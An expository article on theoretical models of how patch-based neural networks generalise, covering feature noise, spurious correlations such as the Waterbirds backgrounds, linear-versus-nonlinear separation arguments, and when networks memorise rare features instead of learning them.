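# Feature-noise patches and spurious patches in theories of how deep networks generalise

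## Images as patches, and how a small network learns from them

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "car" or "cat". Modern classifiers are mostly deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Such a network can classify every training picture correctly and still fail on new ones, sometimes because its answers depend on something other than the object. To prove when that happens, theorists replace the picture with a simple list of patches. Each patch is a vector of numbers, and only some patches carry information about the class. They then train a very small network on such lists and work out mathematically which patches its answers depend on.

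In a photograph of a car parked on grass, the wheel is a core feature because it truly indicates a car, and a patch that shows it is enough to determine the label. If the headlight looks a little like a cat's eye, that resemblance is feature noise, a weak trace of something that would indicate a different class. Camera grain is random noise, which differs in every photograph and is unrelated to any class. The grass is a spurious feature if most cars in the training photographs stand on grass, because it then accompanies the label "car" without indicating a car.

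The headlight example comes from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* by Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), who studied why averaging several networks improves accuracy. Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning*, a plain-language account of the same work, illustrates the likeness with averaged networks that might rate a car picture as 10% like a cat. Headlights, wheels and windows are also separate "views", or ways to recognise a car, and a car that faces the camera may show no wheels. The grass example comes from *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* by Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022). A network trained to recognise cows might learn to detect grass and then memorise the few cows that stand in a desert.

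Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, cut into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. This makes 256 patches of 48 numbers each, since every pixel has three colour values. Patches can also be pieces of the output of an earlier layer in a deep network. A feature is a direction in the space of patches, given by a fixed vector v of length one, and a patch carries the feature if it has a sizeable component along v. This component is measured with the inner product ⟨a, b⟩, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. Theorists usually assume that different features are at right angles to each other.

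The simplest version has two patches. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), one patch is a fixed signal vector multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the class, and the other is random noise. Their order is random. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) still uses one feature patch and one noise patch, but lets the noise distribution have a different shape for each class.

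### The patch-wise network

Four letters keep their meaning throughout. P is the number of patches in an image, n the number of training images, k the number of classes, and q the power in the activation function, which this section explains below. The network itself is one line:

F(x) = Σᵣ Σⱼ σ(⟨wᵣ, xⱼ⟩)

Here x₁ to x_P are the patches of the image x. The vectors w₁, w₂ and so on are the filters, each as long as a patch, and training adjusts their entries. The activation σ is a fixed function of a single number. The network takes the inner product of every filter with every patch, applies σ to each result, and adds everything up. Because it applies every filter to every patch, a wheel on the left of the picture counts the same as one on the right. With two classes, the sign of F gives the predicted class. With k classes, the network computes k such sums, each with its own filters, and predicts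 the class with the largest sum.

Without the activation, the double sum would reduce to a single inner product between the sum of all filters and the sum of all patches, so a hundred patches with small inner products could outweigh one patch with a clear feature. Raising each inner product to a power prevents this. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses σ(z) = z³, which leaves an inner product of 1 unchanged but shrinks 0.1 to 0.001. A hundred patches with inner products of 0.1 therefore add up to 10 in the linear case but only 0.1 after cubing.

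A cube also inflates large values, which the activations of practical networks do not do. The most common of those is the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore use a smoothed ReLU, a compromise between the two, with a small threshold ϱ:

- for z below zero, the output is 0;
- for z between 0 and ϱ, it is z^q / (q ϱ^(q−1));
- for z above ϱ, it is z − (1 − 1/q)ϱ, a straight line.

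With q = 4 and a threshold of 0.1, an inner product of 1 becomes 0.925, while 0.01 becomes 0.0000025. In one variant, Shen and colleagues mirror the curve so that negative inputs give negative outputs, which allows the sum of the outputs to be negative. Cao and colleagues allow negative sums by adding the outputs of one set of filters and subtracting those of another.

This damping of weak responses is an important assumption, because a plain ReLU passes 0.01 through as 0.01. Some results hold without it. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), for example, analyses nearly the same two-patch data with the ordinary ReLU.

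### Training, learning and memorising

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. The margin yF(x) is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the right answer is more decisive. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yF(x))), is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.007 at a margin of 5, and 5 at a margin of −5. For k classes, the cross-entropy loss serves the same purpose.

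Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the n training images in small steps. The filters start as small random vectors, so that F is close to zero for every image. Each step then changes a filter w by

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ gᵢ Σⱼ σ′(⟨w, xᵢⱼ⟩) xᵢⱼ, with gᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(yᵢF(xᵢ))),

where xᵢⱼ is patch j of image i, η is the step size and σ′ is the slope of the activation. In words, the filter absorbs a little of every training patch, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the label. Two factors decide how much. The factor gᵢ starts at one half and drops towards zero once the network classifies image i by a wide margin, so an image that the network already gets right contributes almost nothing further. The slope σ′ is 3z² for the cube, which means that a patch to which the filter barely responds barely changes the filter.

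The second factor makes growth compound. If a filter's inner product with a feature grows at a rate equal to its own square, an inner product that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 after 49 units of time, while one that starts at 0.01 has reached only 0.0196 by then. A modest head start, or a modestly faster rate, becomes a large gap, and most of the theorems about patches rely on some form of this effect.

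It also gives "learning a feature" a definite meaning. At the start of training, the inner product of any filter with a feature v is tiny, about as large as the random starting weights. The network has learned v when at least one filter's inner product with v is large enough to settle the label of an image that contains v. Shen and colleagues ask for an inner product "of order 1". If even the largest inner product is still near its starting size, the network has not learned v, however low its training loss.

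A network can reach a low training loss without any learning in this sense. Shen and colleagues show this with two single-filter networks. In the first, the filter is a large multiple of the sum of all the core features, and it classifies both training images and new images correctly. In the second, the filter is a large multiple of the sum of the training images' own noise vectors, each multiplied by its image's label. When patches have very many entries, unrelated random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so the filter's response to each training image's noise matches that image's label, with little interference from the other noise vectors. The second network has memorised the training images. Its training error (on those n images) is almost zero, but its test error (on new images from the same source) is no better than guessing.

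Cao and colleagues use the update rule above to work out which of the two gradient descent finds. Each update only adds multiples of patches to a filter, so the filter always equals its starting value plus some multiple of the signal plus some multiple of each training image's noise. Tracking these n + 1 multiples is therefore enough to track the filter. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of a noise vector. For their two-patch images, the outcome depends on n times the q-th power of this ratio. If that quantity is large enough, the network learns the signal and the test loss becomes small. If it is too small, the network fits its training images by learning their noise, and the test loss stays high.

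### Spurious correlation and worst-group accuracy

Test error on images from the same source can miss failures caused by a spurious correlation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses this term for an easy pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the true rule. The pattern splits the data into a majority group, where it agrees with the label, and a minority group, where it predicts the wrong label.

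The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset built for the purpose by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *SwordBench* (2026) lists the counts. The last column of the table shows how well a classifier that used only the background would do.

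| Bird | Background | Training images | Test images | Answer from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 2,255 | Right |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 2,255 | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 642 | Right |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 642 | Wrong |

This background classifier would be right on 95% of the training mix, which is the agreement rate, p. But it would misclassify every image in two of the four groups, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, would be zero.

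Trained networks do better than that, though not well. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified all 4,795 training images correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in training, but 60.0% in the worst group. So the network had fitted even the 56 waterbirds on land without learning a rule that held reliably for other birds on the wrong background. Worst-group accuracy depends on the training recipe. Standard training gave Deng and colleagues 70.0%, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 74.9%.

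*Attention IoU* (2025) varies the rate p at which the background agrees with the label. As p rises from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.21, which is strong evidence that the background causes much of the shortfall. But at 50% the background carries no information about the label, and the network still misclassifies about a fifth of its worst group. Some birds are hard to classify, and some labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points to three species in the waterbird class that belong with the landbirds.

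A more direct check is to hide the bird. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) does this for 1,000 test images by blanking out the segments that its model retained. Accuracy stays above 90% in the two groups where bird and background match, but drops to 30.3% and 34.5% in the two where they don't, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Why the network is so small

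Theorists can work out what the patch-wise network will learn, because its training reduces to a handful of inner products. Nobody can yet do this for a ResNet-50 trained on a given set of photographs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares solvable models of this general kind to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems that give physicists intuition for complicated ones. Some models are even simpler, such as those that treat a network as a linear function of its weights, but their internal features hardly change during training, so they can't be used to study which features a network learns, as the patch-wise network can.

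Two-layer networks are still close to the limit of what such proofs can handle. LaBonte and Muthukumar present their June 2026 result as the first to follow a two-layer ReLU network from start to finish as it learns a spurious feature under ordinary training. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each current nonlinear model captures only part of the learning process and that no common framework joins these models.

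Solving even these models means proving upper and lower bounds, not finding a formula for every weight. The bounds hold with high probability, often up to logarithmic factors, and under conditions that real images do not meet. Shen and colleagues, for example, assume that the number of entries in a patch far exceeds the square of the number of training images. Even for a small training set such as Waterbirds, this requires more than 20 million entries, whereas a four-by-four colour patch has 48. They believe that exceeding the number of training images would be enough, but that would still require thousands of entries.

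## Feature noise: patches that carry another class's feature

The simplest two-patch images contain only a signal and random noise. More complex models add feature noise, which consists of faint traces of other classes, but theorists define the term differently. The definition matters because a suitable network overcomes feature noise in most of these models, but in one of them feature noise reverses the network's predictions.

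### The original definition

Allen-Zhu and Li give each of the k classes two core features, which makes 2k features in all. To keep the statement short, they let the other quantities depend on k, with P = k² patches and an upper bound γ = k^−1.5 on feature noise. For 100 classes this means 200 features, 10,000 patches and γ = 0.001. Their recipe for an image has five steps:

1. Draw the label y at random.
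2. Go through the features of all other classes and include each one with probability s/k, where s lies between 1 and k^0.2. With 100 classes, this adds between two and five off-class features on average.
3. Give each included feature, and both core features of class y, a few patches of its own. Their number does not grow with k, and they may lie anywhere in the image.
4. Fill each of these patches with xⱼ = zⱼv + Σᵤ αⱼᵤu + ξⱼ, where v is the feature that owns the patch.
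5. Fill all remaining patches with xⱼ = Σᵤ αⱼᵤu + ξⱼ.

The term zⱼv is the feature at its proper strength. The sum over u is the feature noise, which includes all 2k features, each with a strength αⱼᵤ between 0 and γ. The last term, ξⱼ, is Gaussian random noise. The first four steps use only a handful of the 10,000 patches, so nearly all patches contain only feature noise and random noise.

Multi-view and single-view images differ in their feature strengths zⱼ. In a multi-view image, the strengths of each core feature of the image's own class add up to at least 1 over its patches, while those of an off-class feature add up to at most 0.4. In a single-view image, only one of the class's own features reaches 1, and the other has a total strength of about ρ, which shrinks as the number of classes k grows. For simplicity, Allen-Zhu and Li set ρ = k^−0.01. This is still 0.95 for 100 classes and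 drops to 0.1 only when k reaches 10^100, so their formulas describe the limit of very large k rather than a real dataset. Their appendix gives a second set of example values with ρ = k^−0.2, which is 0.4 for 100 classes.

A cat's features can therefore appear in a car picture at two very different strengths. An off-class feature has a total strength of up to 0.4, concentrated in a few patches. Feature noise has a strength of at most 0.001 per patch, but it can be present in every patch. The headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye, which Allen-Zhu and Li give a strength of 0.1 in their informal example, is an off-class feature, although it is also feature noise in the looser sense of a weak trace of another class. From here on, "feature noise" in their model means only the faint αⱼᵤ.

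The limit of 0.4 on each off-class feature keeps these features from determining how a multi-view image is classified. Even if both features of one wrong class appear, they add up to at most 0.8, less than the 1 that a single view of the right class contributes. They do determine the classification when an image clearly shows only one view and the network has never learned that view.

Allen-Zhu and Li restrict the faint noise only by the upper bound γ. Its strengths may depend on the label or on anything else in the image. They may all be zero or all equal γ, and some of the noise may point along the image's own core features. The theorems cover all these cases. The bound comes from the proof, not from measurements. For 100 classes, an activation with q = 4 and 100 filters per class, the proof's conditions allow a γ of up to 0.001, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the example value is exactly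 at the limit.

### How later papers define it

When the sign of a single vector v indicates the class, as in the two-patch images, an image with label y contains the core feature yv, and a trace of the wrong class is −αyv, a faint copy with the opposite sign. Shen and colleagues point out that using a single vector loses no generality in their setting, because if each class had its own vector, v could be the difference between the two.

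*Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses this sign convention to study why Adam, a popular training method, sometimes gives worse test results than gradient descent. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2023) returns to many classes with two features each to study Mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images.

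| Source | Feature noise | Which patches have it | Must it point to a wrong class? | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Any mixture of all 2k features, each with strength 0 to γ | All | No | Rules out linear classifiers; the activation suppresses it |
| Zou and colleagues | −αyv | The noise patch of every image | Yes | Makes a network that memorises noise learn v with the wrong sign |
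| Shen and colleagues | −αyv′, where v′ is one of several core features | Background patches | Yes | Separates linear from nonlinear models |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | A mixture of features from a few wrong classes, each with strength around k^−1.5 | All patches without a core feature of the image's class | Yes | Rules out linear classifiers; the activation suppresses it |

Unlike the other definitions, the one by Zou and colleagues does not involve feature noise accumulating across patches. Each image has two patches, yv and a noise patch, and the noise patch consists of the feature noise −αyv plus Gaussian noise in some of its entries. A linear model that adds the two patches gets (1 − α)yv plus random noise. In their experiments α is 0.2, so 0.8 of the signal remains, with the correct sign. The feature noise instead causes harm during training. It shares a patch with the random noise,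 so a filter that learns to fit the random noise also learns −αyv. Under Adam, this can reverse what the filter has learned about v. Zou and colleagues call their distribution an extreme case because it has only one feature and every image contains feature noise.

The other three definitions rely on large numbers of patches, but they differ in how strictly they require the noise to accumulate across them. Chidambaram and colleagues choose a small, fixed number of wrong classes for each image and put the features of all of them into every background patch. They also give each feature's strength a lower limit of the same order as its upper limit. A car picture with traces of cat therefore has them in every background patch. Their model has no random noise. Allen-Zhu and Li allow feature noise to accumulate across patches but do not require it.

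Shen and colleagues put strong Gaussian noise, which the network can memorise, in one patch per image and only feature noise in the background patches. They state that their results need the feature noise only to establish the gap between linear and nonlinear models. Their findings about which views a network learns, and about what data augmentation changes, would hold without it (α = 0), so their paper is not evidence that feature noise misleads networks.

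### Neighbouring kinds of noise

Random noise also points slightly towards other classes by accident. In the model of Allen-Zhu and Li, the random noise in a background patch has a length of about γk, which is 0.1 for 100 classes, but it spreads over all entries of the patch. If a patch has a million entries, the component along any given feature is typically 0.0001. These accidental components have random signs, so 10,000 of them typically add up to only 0.01, whereas 10,000 feature-noise components of 0.001 with the same sign add up to 10. Zou and colleagues avoid the overlap by setting the random noise to zero in the one entry that v occupies.

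Label noise is a fault in the label, not the picture. Waterbirds, for example, puts three landbird species in the waterbird class, although the photographs show landbirds clearly. A network can fit such an image only by memorising it or by learning something false. With feature noise, the label is right and the correct feature is present at full strength, so a network that has learned the core features classifies the image correctly. A photograph of a car with a cat sitting on the bonnet has neither kind of noise. Its label, "car", is correct, but the cat's feature is at full strength, well above the limit of 0.4 in the definition of feature noise.

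Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately leave label noise out of their model. In their experiments, averaging networks helped considerably on standard image datasets with essentially no label noise, but did not seem to help on artificial Gaussian-like data, even when 10% of the labels were wrong. These results count against one common explanation for the benefit of averaging, that it cancels the effects of wrong labels and imperfect training.

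A spurious feature indicates no class at all, like grass in a dataset of cars and cats. Shen and colleagues describe it as a noise vector that appears in more than one image, and they place it at right angles to every core feature. Spurious features are hardest to distinguish from feature noise when their content comes from another class. In their experiments, Chidambaram and colleagues attached a second image to every training image as additional colour channels, always taken from the same wrong class. Pictures of one class might always come with a picture of a ship, for example. That ship is a spurious feature because it sits in channels where no ship ever determines the label, and its direction in patch space differs from that of a ship in the ordinary channels. A faint ship in the ordinary channels would be feature noise.

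*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* uses another kind of noise, whose shape depends on the class. Suppose the noise in car pictures varies strongly along some direction a and weakly along another direction b, and the noise in cat pictures does the reverse. Both noises average to zero, so a linear classifier gains nothing from them, but a nonlinear network could use the size of the component along a, whatever its sign, as a clue to the class. This noise is easy to confuse with the noise patch of Zou and colleagues, whose distribution also depends on the class. In their patch, however, the class changes the average, −αyv, and the spread around it is the same for both classes. Only a difference in the average along a core feature counts as feature noise.

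### Why many faint patches defeat a linear classifier

A linear classifier, in this setting, is the patch-wise network without its activation, with one filter for each class. The argument that such a classifier fails, which Allen-Zhu and Li sketch and later papers make precise, has five premises:

1. The classifier applies the same filter to every patch and adds up the results.
2. The core features occupy few patches and have a total strength of about 1.
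3. Traces of one wrong class occupy most of the other patches, all with the same sign.
4. The number of those patches times the strength of each trace is greater than 1.
5. This happens to every class. Some car pictures have traces of cat, and some cat pictures have traces of car.

Suppose a picture with 10,000 patches contains one view of a car, with strength 1, and each class's filter equals its core feature. The car score is about 1. If every patch also contains the cat feature with strength 0.001, the cat score is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, so the classifier predicts "cat" by a margin of about 9.

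If the network raises each response to the fourth power before adding, the car patch still contributes 1. Each trace contributes 0.001⁴, or 10^−12, and all 10,000 together contribute 10^−8. With the smoothed ReLU and a threshold of 0.1, the noise total is 0.0000025 and the car's contribution is 0.925, so the network classifies the image as a car by a wide margin.

One might hope to rescue the linear classifier with better filters. A short calculation rules this out when there are three or more classes. Ignore the random noise, and let T be the total strength of the traces, which is 10 in the example. Suppose that some linear classifier handles every combination of image class and trace class correctly. Swap the names of the classes in every possible way and average the resulting classifiers. The average also handles every combination correctly, because each correct answer is a linear inequality,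 and it treats all classes alike. Each filter then has some inner product a with its own class's feature and some inner product b with every other feature. For the car picture with traces of cat, the scores are:

- car: a + bT
- cat: b + aT
- any other class: b + bT

The car score is higher than the third kind of score only if a is greater than b. It is higher than the cat score only if (a − b)(1 − T) is positive, so T must also be less than 1. If the traces add up to more than the core feature, no choice of a and b meets both conditions.

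Chidambaram and colleagues prove that their conditions permit image distributions for which, with high probability, every linear classifier misclassifies at least one training image. The probability is close to 1 only if the number of training images is much larger than k², roughly the number of ways to pair an image's class with a different class. They do not show that every distribution in their family has this property, or how many images the linear classifier misclassifies.

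### The two-class case

The calculation has an exception with two classes, because there is no third score to beat. If the traces of feature noise always add up to more than 1, whichever class dominates the picture as a whole must be the wrong one, so a classifier can find the right class by setting a below b and predicting the other class.

Shen and colleagues close this loophole by letting the total vary. Let Λ be the total strength of the feature noise in an image, and μ the probability that Λ exceeds 1. They allow the linear classifier more freedom than premise 1 does, with a separate weight for each feature at each patch position. Call the smallest of these weights Δ, and consider an image whose core feature happens to meet exactly that weight. The core feature contributes Δ towards the right answer. The feature noise counts against it with weights of at least Δ, so the total in favour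 of the right answer is at most

Δ − ΛΔ = Δ(1 − Λ).

If Δ is positive, this is negative whenever Λ exceeds 1. If Δ is zero or negative, it cannot be positive when Λ is 1 or less. Either way, the classifier fails on some images. (The second case in the original proof has a sign slip, which this form of the bound repairs.)

The resulting theorem puts the linear classifier's error above the smaller of μ and 1 − μ, multiplied by the frequency of the rarest feature and divided by the number of patches. This bound is zero when the noise always exceeds 1 or never does, consistent with the loophole. For 10,000 patches, ten equally common features and μ = 0.5, it guarantees an error of only five in a million, which is far too small to support the claim in the paper's introduction that a linear model cannot reach a low test error. The bound is weak mostly because the classifier can use different weights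 at different positions, so one bad weight spoils only the images whose core feature lands at that position. If the classifier must use the same filter everywhere, the same argument works without dividing by the number of patches, and the guaranteed error in this example rises to 5%.

The other half of their theorem shows that a nonlinear network can make no mistakes. A single filter, the sum of all core features, is enough. The core patch contributes 1/q to the right answer, and the background subtracts at most α^q P/q. For α = 0.001, q = 3 and 10,000 patches, the background removes at most a hundred-thousandth of the signal.

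The gap between too little noise and too much depends on the model. For Allen-Zhu and Li's example values with 100 classes, traces below 0.0001 could never add up to 1, and the proof does not cover traces above 0.001. The range is narrower for Shen and colleagues. In their example, an image has as many patches as a patch has entries. With a million of each, their conditions allow an α between roughly 0.000001 and 0.000002, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They say they did not try to find the best upper limit, since they used the feature noise only for the comparison with linear models.

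### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that the traces share a direction. Suppose instead that each patch has a trace of all 200 features, with strengths drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.001. Over 10,000 patches, each feature then collects a total of about 5, but two features' totals typically differ by only 0.04. A linear classifier compares scores, so these traces would barely affect it, even though each total is larger than the signal of 1. If each patch had a trace of just one randomly chosen feature, the totals would be about 0.05 each, which is also harmless.

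Patches with full-strength traces of one wrong class can outweigh a core feature of strength 1 only if they outnumber patches with traces of the right class by 1,000, a tenth of the picture. This could happen if a car stood in front of a wall whose texture resembled fur, but not if the patches resembled cats, boats and birds at random. In a 64-by-64-pixel picture with 256 patches, the traces would need an average strength of about 0.004 toward one wrong class. That is a small amount, but Allen-Zhu and Li do not measure it. They only state that most patches in an image are random noise or faint feature noise.

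In the nonlinear network, the filters must not become too long, because a smoothed ReLU suppresses an input only if the input stays below the threshold. The next table continues the example of the car picture, with a threshold of 0.1, q = 4 and a trace of the cat feature in all 10,000 patches. The first column gives the length of both filters.

| Filter length | Car score | Cat score from feature noise | Answer |
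|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.0000025 | Car |
| 10 | 9.925 | 0.025 | Car |
| 100 | 99.925 | 250 | Cat |
| 1,000 | 999.925 | 9,250 | Cat |

The answer changes at a length of about 74, beyond which the activation treats the traces more and more as the linear classifier does. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the filters' inner products with the core features stay moderate throughout the training they analyse. Shen and colleagues limit the training time, mainly because the weights can otherwise grow too large. They suggest that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could remove the need for this limit.

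A pure power such as z⁴ has no threshold and would give the right answer at every filter length in the table, but it fails on the stronger off-class features. Suppose a car feature has a total strength of 1 spread over four patches, 0.25 in each, and a cat feature of strength 0.4 sits in a single patch. Fourth powers give the car 0.016 and the cat 0.026, whereas the smoothed ReLU gives the car 0.7 and the cat 0.325. The activation must therefore shrink faint inputs to almost nothing and treat strong inputs roughly in proportion to their size. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that polynomials of low degree cannot do both, and they conjecture that kernel methods, which learn only a weighting of features fixed in advance, fail as well. In the simpler data of Shen and colleagues, the core feature always has full strength, and they note that a kernel method based on q-th powers can handle the feature noise.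 Their data therefore separate neural networks from linear models but not from kernel methods.

The figure of 10^−8 also assumes perfect filters. Trained filters keep some of their random starting values, which have a typical size of 0.1 for 100 classes in Allen-Zhu and Li's example. The random noise in a background patch has a length of about 0.1, so these remaining values typically produce a response of 0.01, ten times the response to feature noise. The proof bounds a trained filter's response to a background patch at about this size, up to logarithmic factors. The fourth powers of these responses add up to 0.0001 per filter, or 0.01 for 100 filters. Dividing by four times the cube of a threshold of 0.1 gives a bound of 2.5, which is larger than the signal itself. Real responses would add up to less, since about half of them are negative and the activation sets those to zero. But at 100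 classes, the bound alone does not guarantee that the network suppresses the background. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, and the theorem applies only when k is sufficiently large.

Chidambaram and colleagues leave a wider margin by using the eighth power instead of the fourth. They need this margin because their threshold is only about 1/k. With 100 classes, that is about 0.01, ten times the strength of the feature noise. They stress that their numerical choices are far from the tightest possible. Some are extreme, such as the requirement that a patch have at least on the order of k^20 entries, or 10^40 for 100 classes.

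With the ordinary ReLU, which does not shrink small inputs, the traces of cat again add up to 10 against a car score of 1, as in the linear case. Results that use the ordinary ReLU on two-patch images avoid this problem because each image has only one noise patch, so traces cannot accumulate. A ReLU with a bias does even better than the smoothed version. If the network subtracts 0.1 from each response before applying the ReLU, the car patch gives 0.9 and every trace gives zero. Shen and colleagues describe their activation as a smoothed form of this biased ReLU, with the bias fixed in advance. Practical networks usually have biases or similar adjustable offsets, so they can represent the required threshold, but they have to learn its value, whereas the proofs build it into the activation before training begins.

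## Which features are learned before the rest is memorised

The damping that makes feature noise harmless also slows the learning of any core feature that few training images contain, so the network may memorise those images before it learns the feature. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with photographs in which nearly all the cows face right. A network could learn what a right-facing cow looks like, memorise the few that face left, and then fail on new left-facing cows.

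For this calculation, Shen and colleagues leave out feature noise. Each image in their model contains exactly one of K core features, and ρ is the share of images that contain a given one. (Allen-Zhu and Li use the same letter for the strength of a weak view.) A second patch contains Gaussian noise. Every feature has length 1, and the noise has length about σ, which is a number here, not the activation function σ(z).

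### The growth law

Let A be the inner product of a filter with a feature v. Each training step adds multiples of the training patches to the filter. Images with other features leave A unchanged, because their features are at right angles to v. The remaining images, a share ρ of the total, have feature patches yv. The update multiplies these patches by y, so the signs cancel and all these images change A in the same direction.

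The strength of each push is the loss factor, which starts at one half, times the slope of the activation. Below a threshold of 1, Shen and colleagues use the activation z^q/q, whose slope is z^(q−1). Together this gives

A′ = ½ ρ A^(q−1),

where A′ is the growth of A per unit of training time (the number of steps times the step size).

For q = 3, the equation means that 1/A falls at the constant rate ρ/2. It starts near 1/σ₀, where σ₀ is the typical size of the random initial weights, and the network has learned the feature when it reaches 1. For general q above 2, the quantity that falls steadily is 1/A^(q−2), and the learning time is of order

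1 / (ρ σ₀^(q−2)).

A feature that is half as common takes twice as long.

The response to one training image's noise vector ξ follows a similar law. Let B = y⟨w, ξ⟩, which is positive when the response favours the right label. Only one of the n images pushes B upwards, so 1/n replaces ρ. On the other hand, the inner product of ξ with itself is σ², which speeds up the growth:

B′ = (σ² / 2n) B^(q−1).

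B also starts higher than A, at about σ₀σ, because random weights respond more strongly to a longer vector. The time to memorise the image is therefore of order

n / (σ₀^(q−2) σ^q).

Of the q powers of σ, two come from the faster growth and the other q − 2 from the higher start.

### The cutoff frequency

The network learns a feature before it memorises the images that contain it if the first time is shorter than the second, which requires

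ρ > σ^q / n.

The rule does not depend on the size of the initial weights, since smaller weights delay both processes equally. Multiplying it by n shows that a feature must appear in more than about σ^q training images, however large the training set is.

Suppose there are 10,000 training images, the noise is five times as long as a feature, and q = 3. The cutoff is then 125 images, or 1.25%. The table follows several features with initial weights of size 0.01. By the equation for B, the network memorises an image after 15,200 units of time, so the last column shows how much of each feature it has learned by then.

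| Frequency | Training images | Time to learn | Inner product at time 15,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 396 | Learned |
| 5% | 500 | 3,960 | Learned |
| 2% | 200 | 9,900 | Learned |
| 1% | 100 | 19,800 | 0.042 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 39,600 | 0.016 |

The growth rates of the 2% and 1% features differ only by a factor of two, but the network learns the first and barely moves towards the second, because growth speeds up as a feature is learned. The inner product with the 2% feature takes 9,000 units to climb from 0.01 to 0.1, and only 900 more to reach 1. If something interrupts a feature's growth before that final climb, its inner product stays close to its starting value.

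A stops growing because an image's loss factor drops towards zero once the network has fitted that image. Only images that contain v increase A, so if the network fits these images through their noise, A stalls. When a feature is common, the network learns it first, the loss factors of the images containing it shrink, and their noise stays unmemorised. Shen and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of the generalising filter and the memorising one, which contains the frequent features plus the noise of those training images whose feature was too rare.

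On a new image with the 1% feature, the filter's response to the feature is 0.042, while its response to the fresh noise patch is typically about 0.05 with a random sign, so the prediction is not much better than a guess.

The two-patch result of Cao and colleagues is the special case in which every image contains the same feature. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then 1/σ, so their condition on n · SNR^q compares n with σ^q, which is the same cutoff with ρ = 1. Their proof has the same two stages. Until some inner product reaches order one, all loss factors stay roughly constant and a gap opens between signal and noise. Afterwards the loss factors shrink, but the gap remains.

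### What Theorem 3 guarantees

Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for one common feature and many rare ones. The common feature appears in a fixed share of the images, and each rare feature appears in far fewer than σ^q images. The noise must be strong enough that σ^q is far above 1, but weak enough that σ^q is far below n. The number of filters, C, is of order log d, where d is the number of entries in a patch.

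Gradient descent runs until the network first classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least constant size. With high probability, the network has learned none of the rare features at that moment or at any earlier one, and its test error is at least

(½ − O(1/√C)) × (total frequency of the rare features).

The factor of one half arises because the network can only guess on images whose features it has not learned. If the rare features together account for half of all images, a network with perfect training accuracy still misclassifies about a quarter of new ones. C grows so slowly that the correction term can be sizeable even for very large patches. With ten billion entries per patch, log d is 23 and 1/√C is about 0.2, so the one half could shrink to about 0.3, depending on a constant the theorem does not specify. A companion theorem shows that the same network learns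 every feature if data augmentation first makes them equally frequent.

### How large the dimension must be

The requirement that d far exceed n² comes from the other images' noise, which the derivation of B′ ignored. Two noise vectors have an inner product of about σ²/√d, and n such overlaps can outweigh the image's own contribution of σ² unless √d is far larger than n. The bound assumes the overlaps all have the same sign. At the start of training the signs are random and the overlaps mostly cancel, so d far above n might be enough. But the filters soon depend on these noise vectors, and Shen and colleagues do not prove that the overlaps continue to cancel.

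The paper's own example of admissible parameters shows how remote the proven case is. It sets q = 3, n = d^0.33, σ = d^0.1 and K = d^0.06, with one feature in half of the images and the others sharing the rest. The cutoff is then d^−0.03 and each rare feature has a frequency of about ½d^−0.06, so apart from the factor of two, the cutoff is only d^0.03 times higher. For d = 10^10, d^0.03 is 2, there are about 2,000 training images, and the cutoff is 1,000 images. Each of the three rare features appears in about 330 images, well below the cutoff. But the common feature appears in 1,000, exactly at the cutoff, so it is unclear whether the network would learn even that one. For d^0.03 to reach 10, d must be about 10^33. Another condition of the theorem, which limits the number of images and features, holds by a factor of only d^0.01, which reaches 10 at d = 10^100.

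The theorem therefore proves that the effect exists in a limit, but it gives no reliable estimate of the effect's size for any patch in a real network. The worked example with 125 images relies on the heuristic calculation, not the proof.

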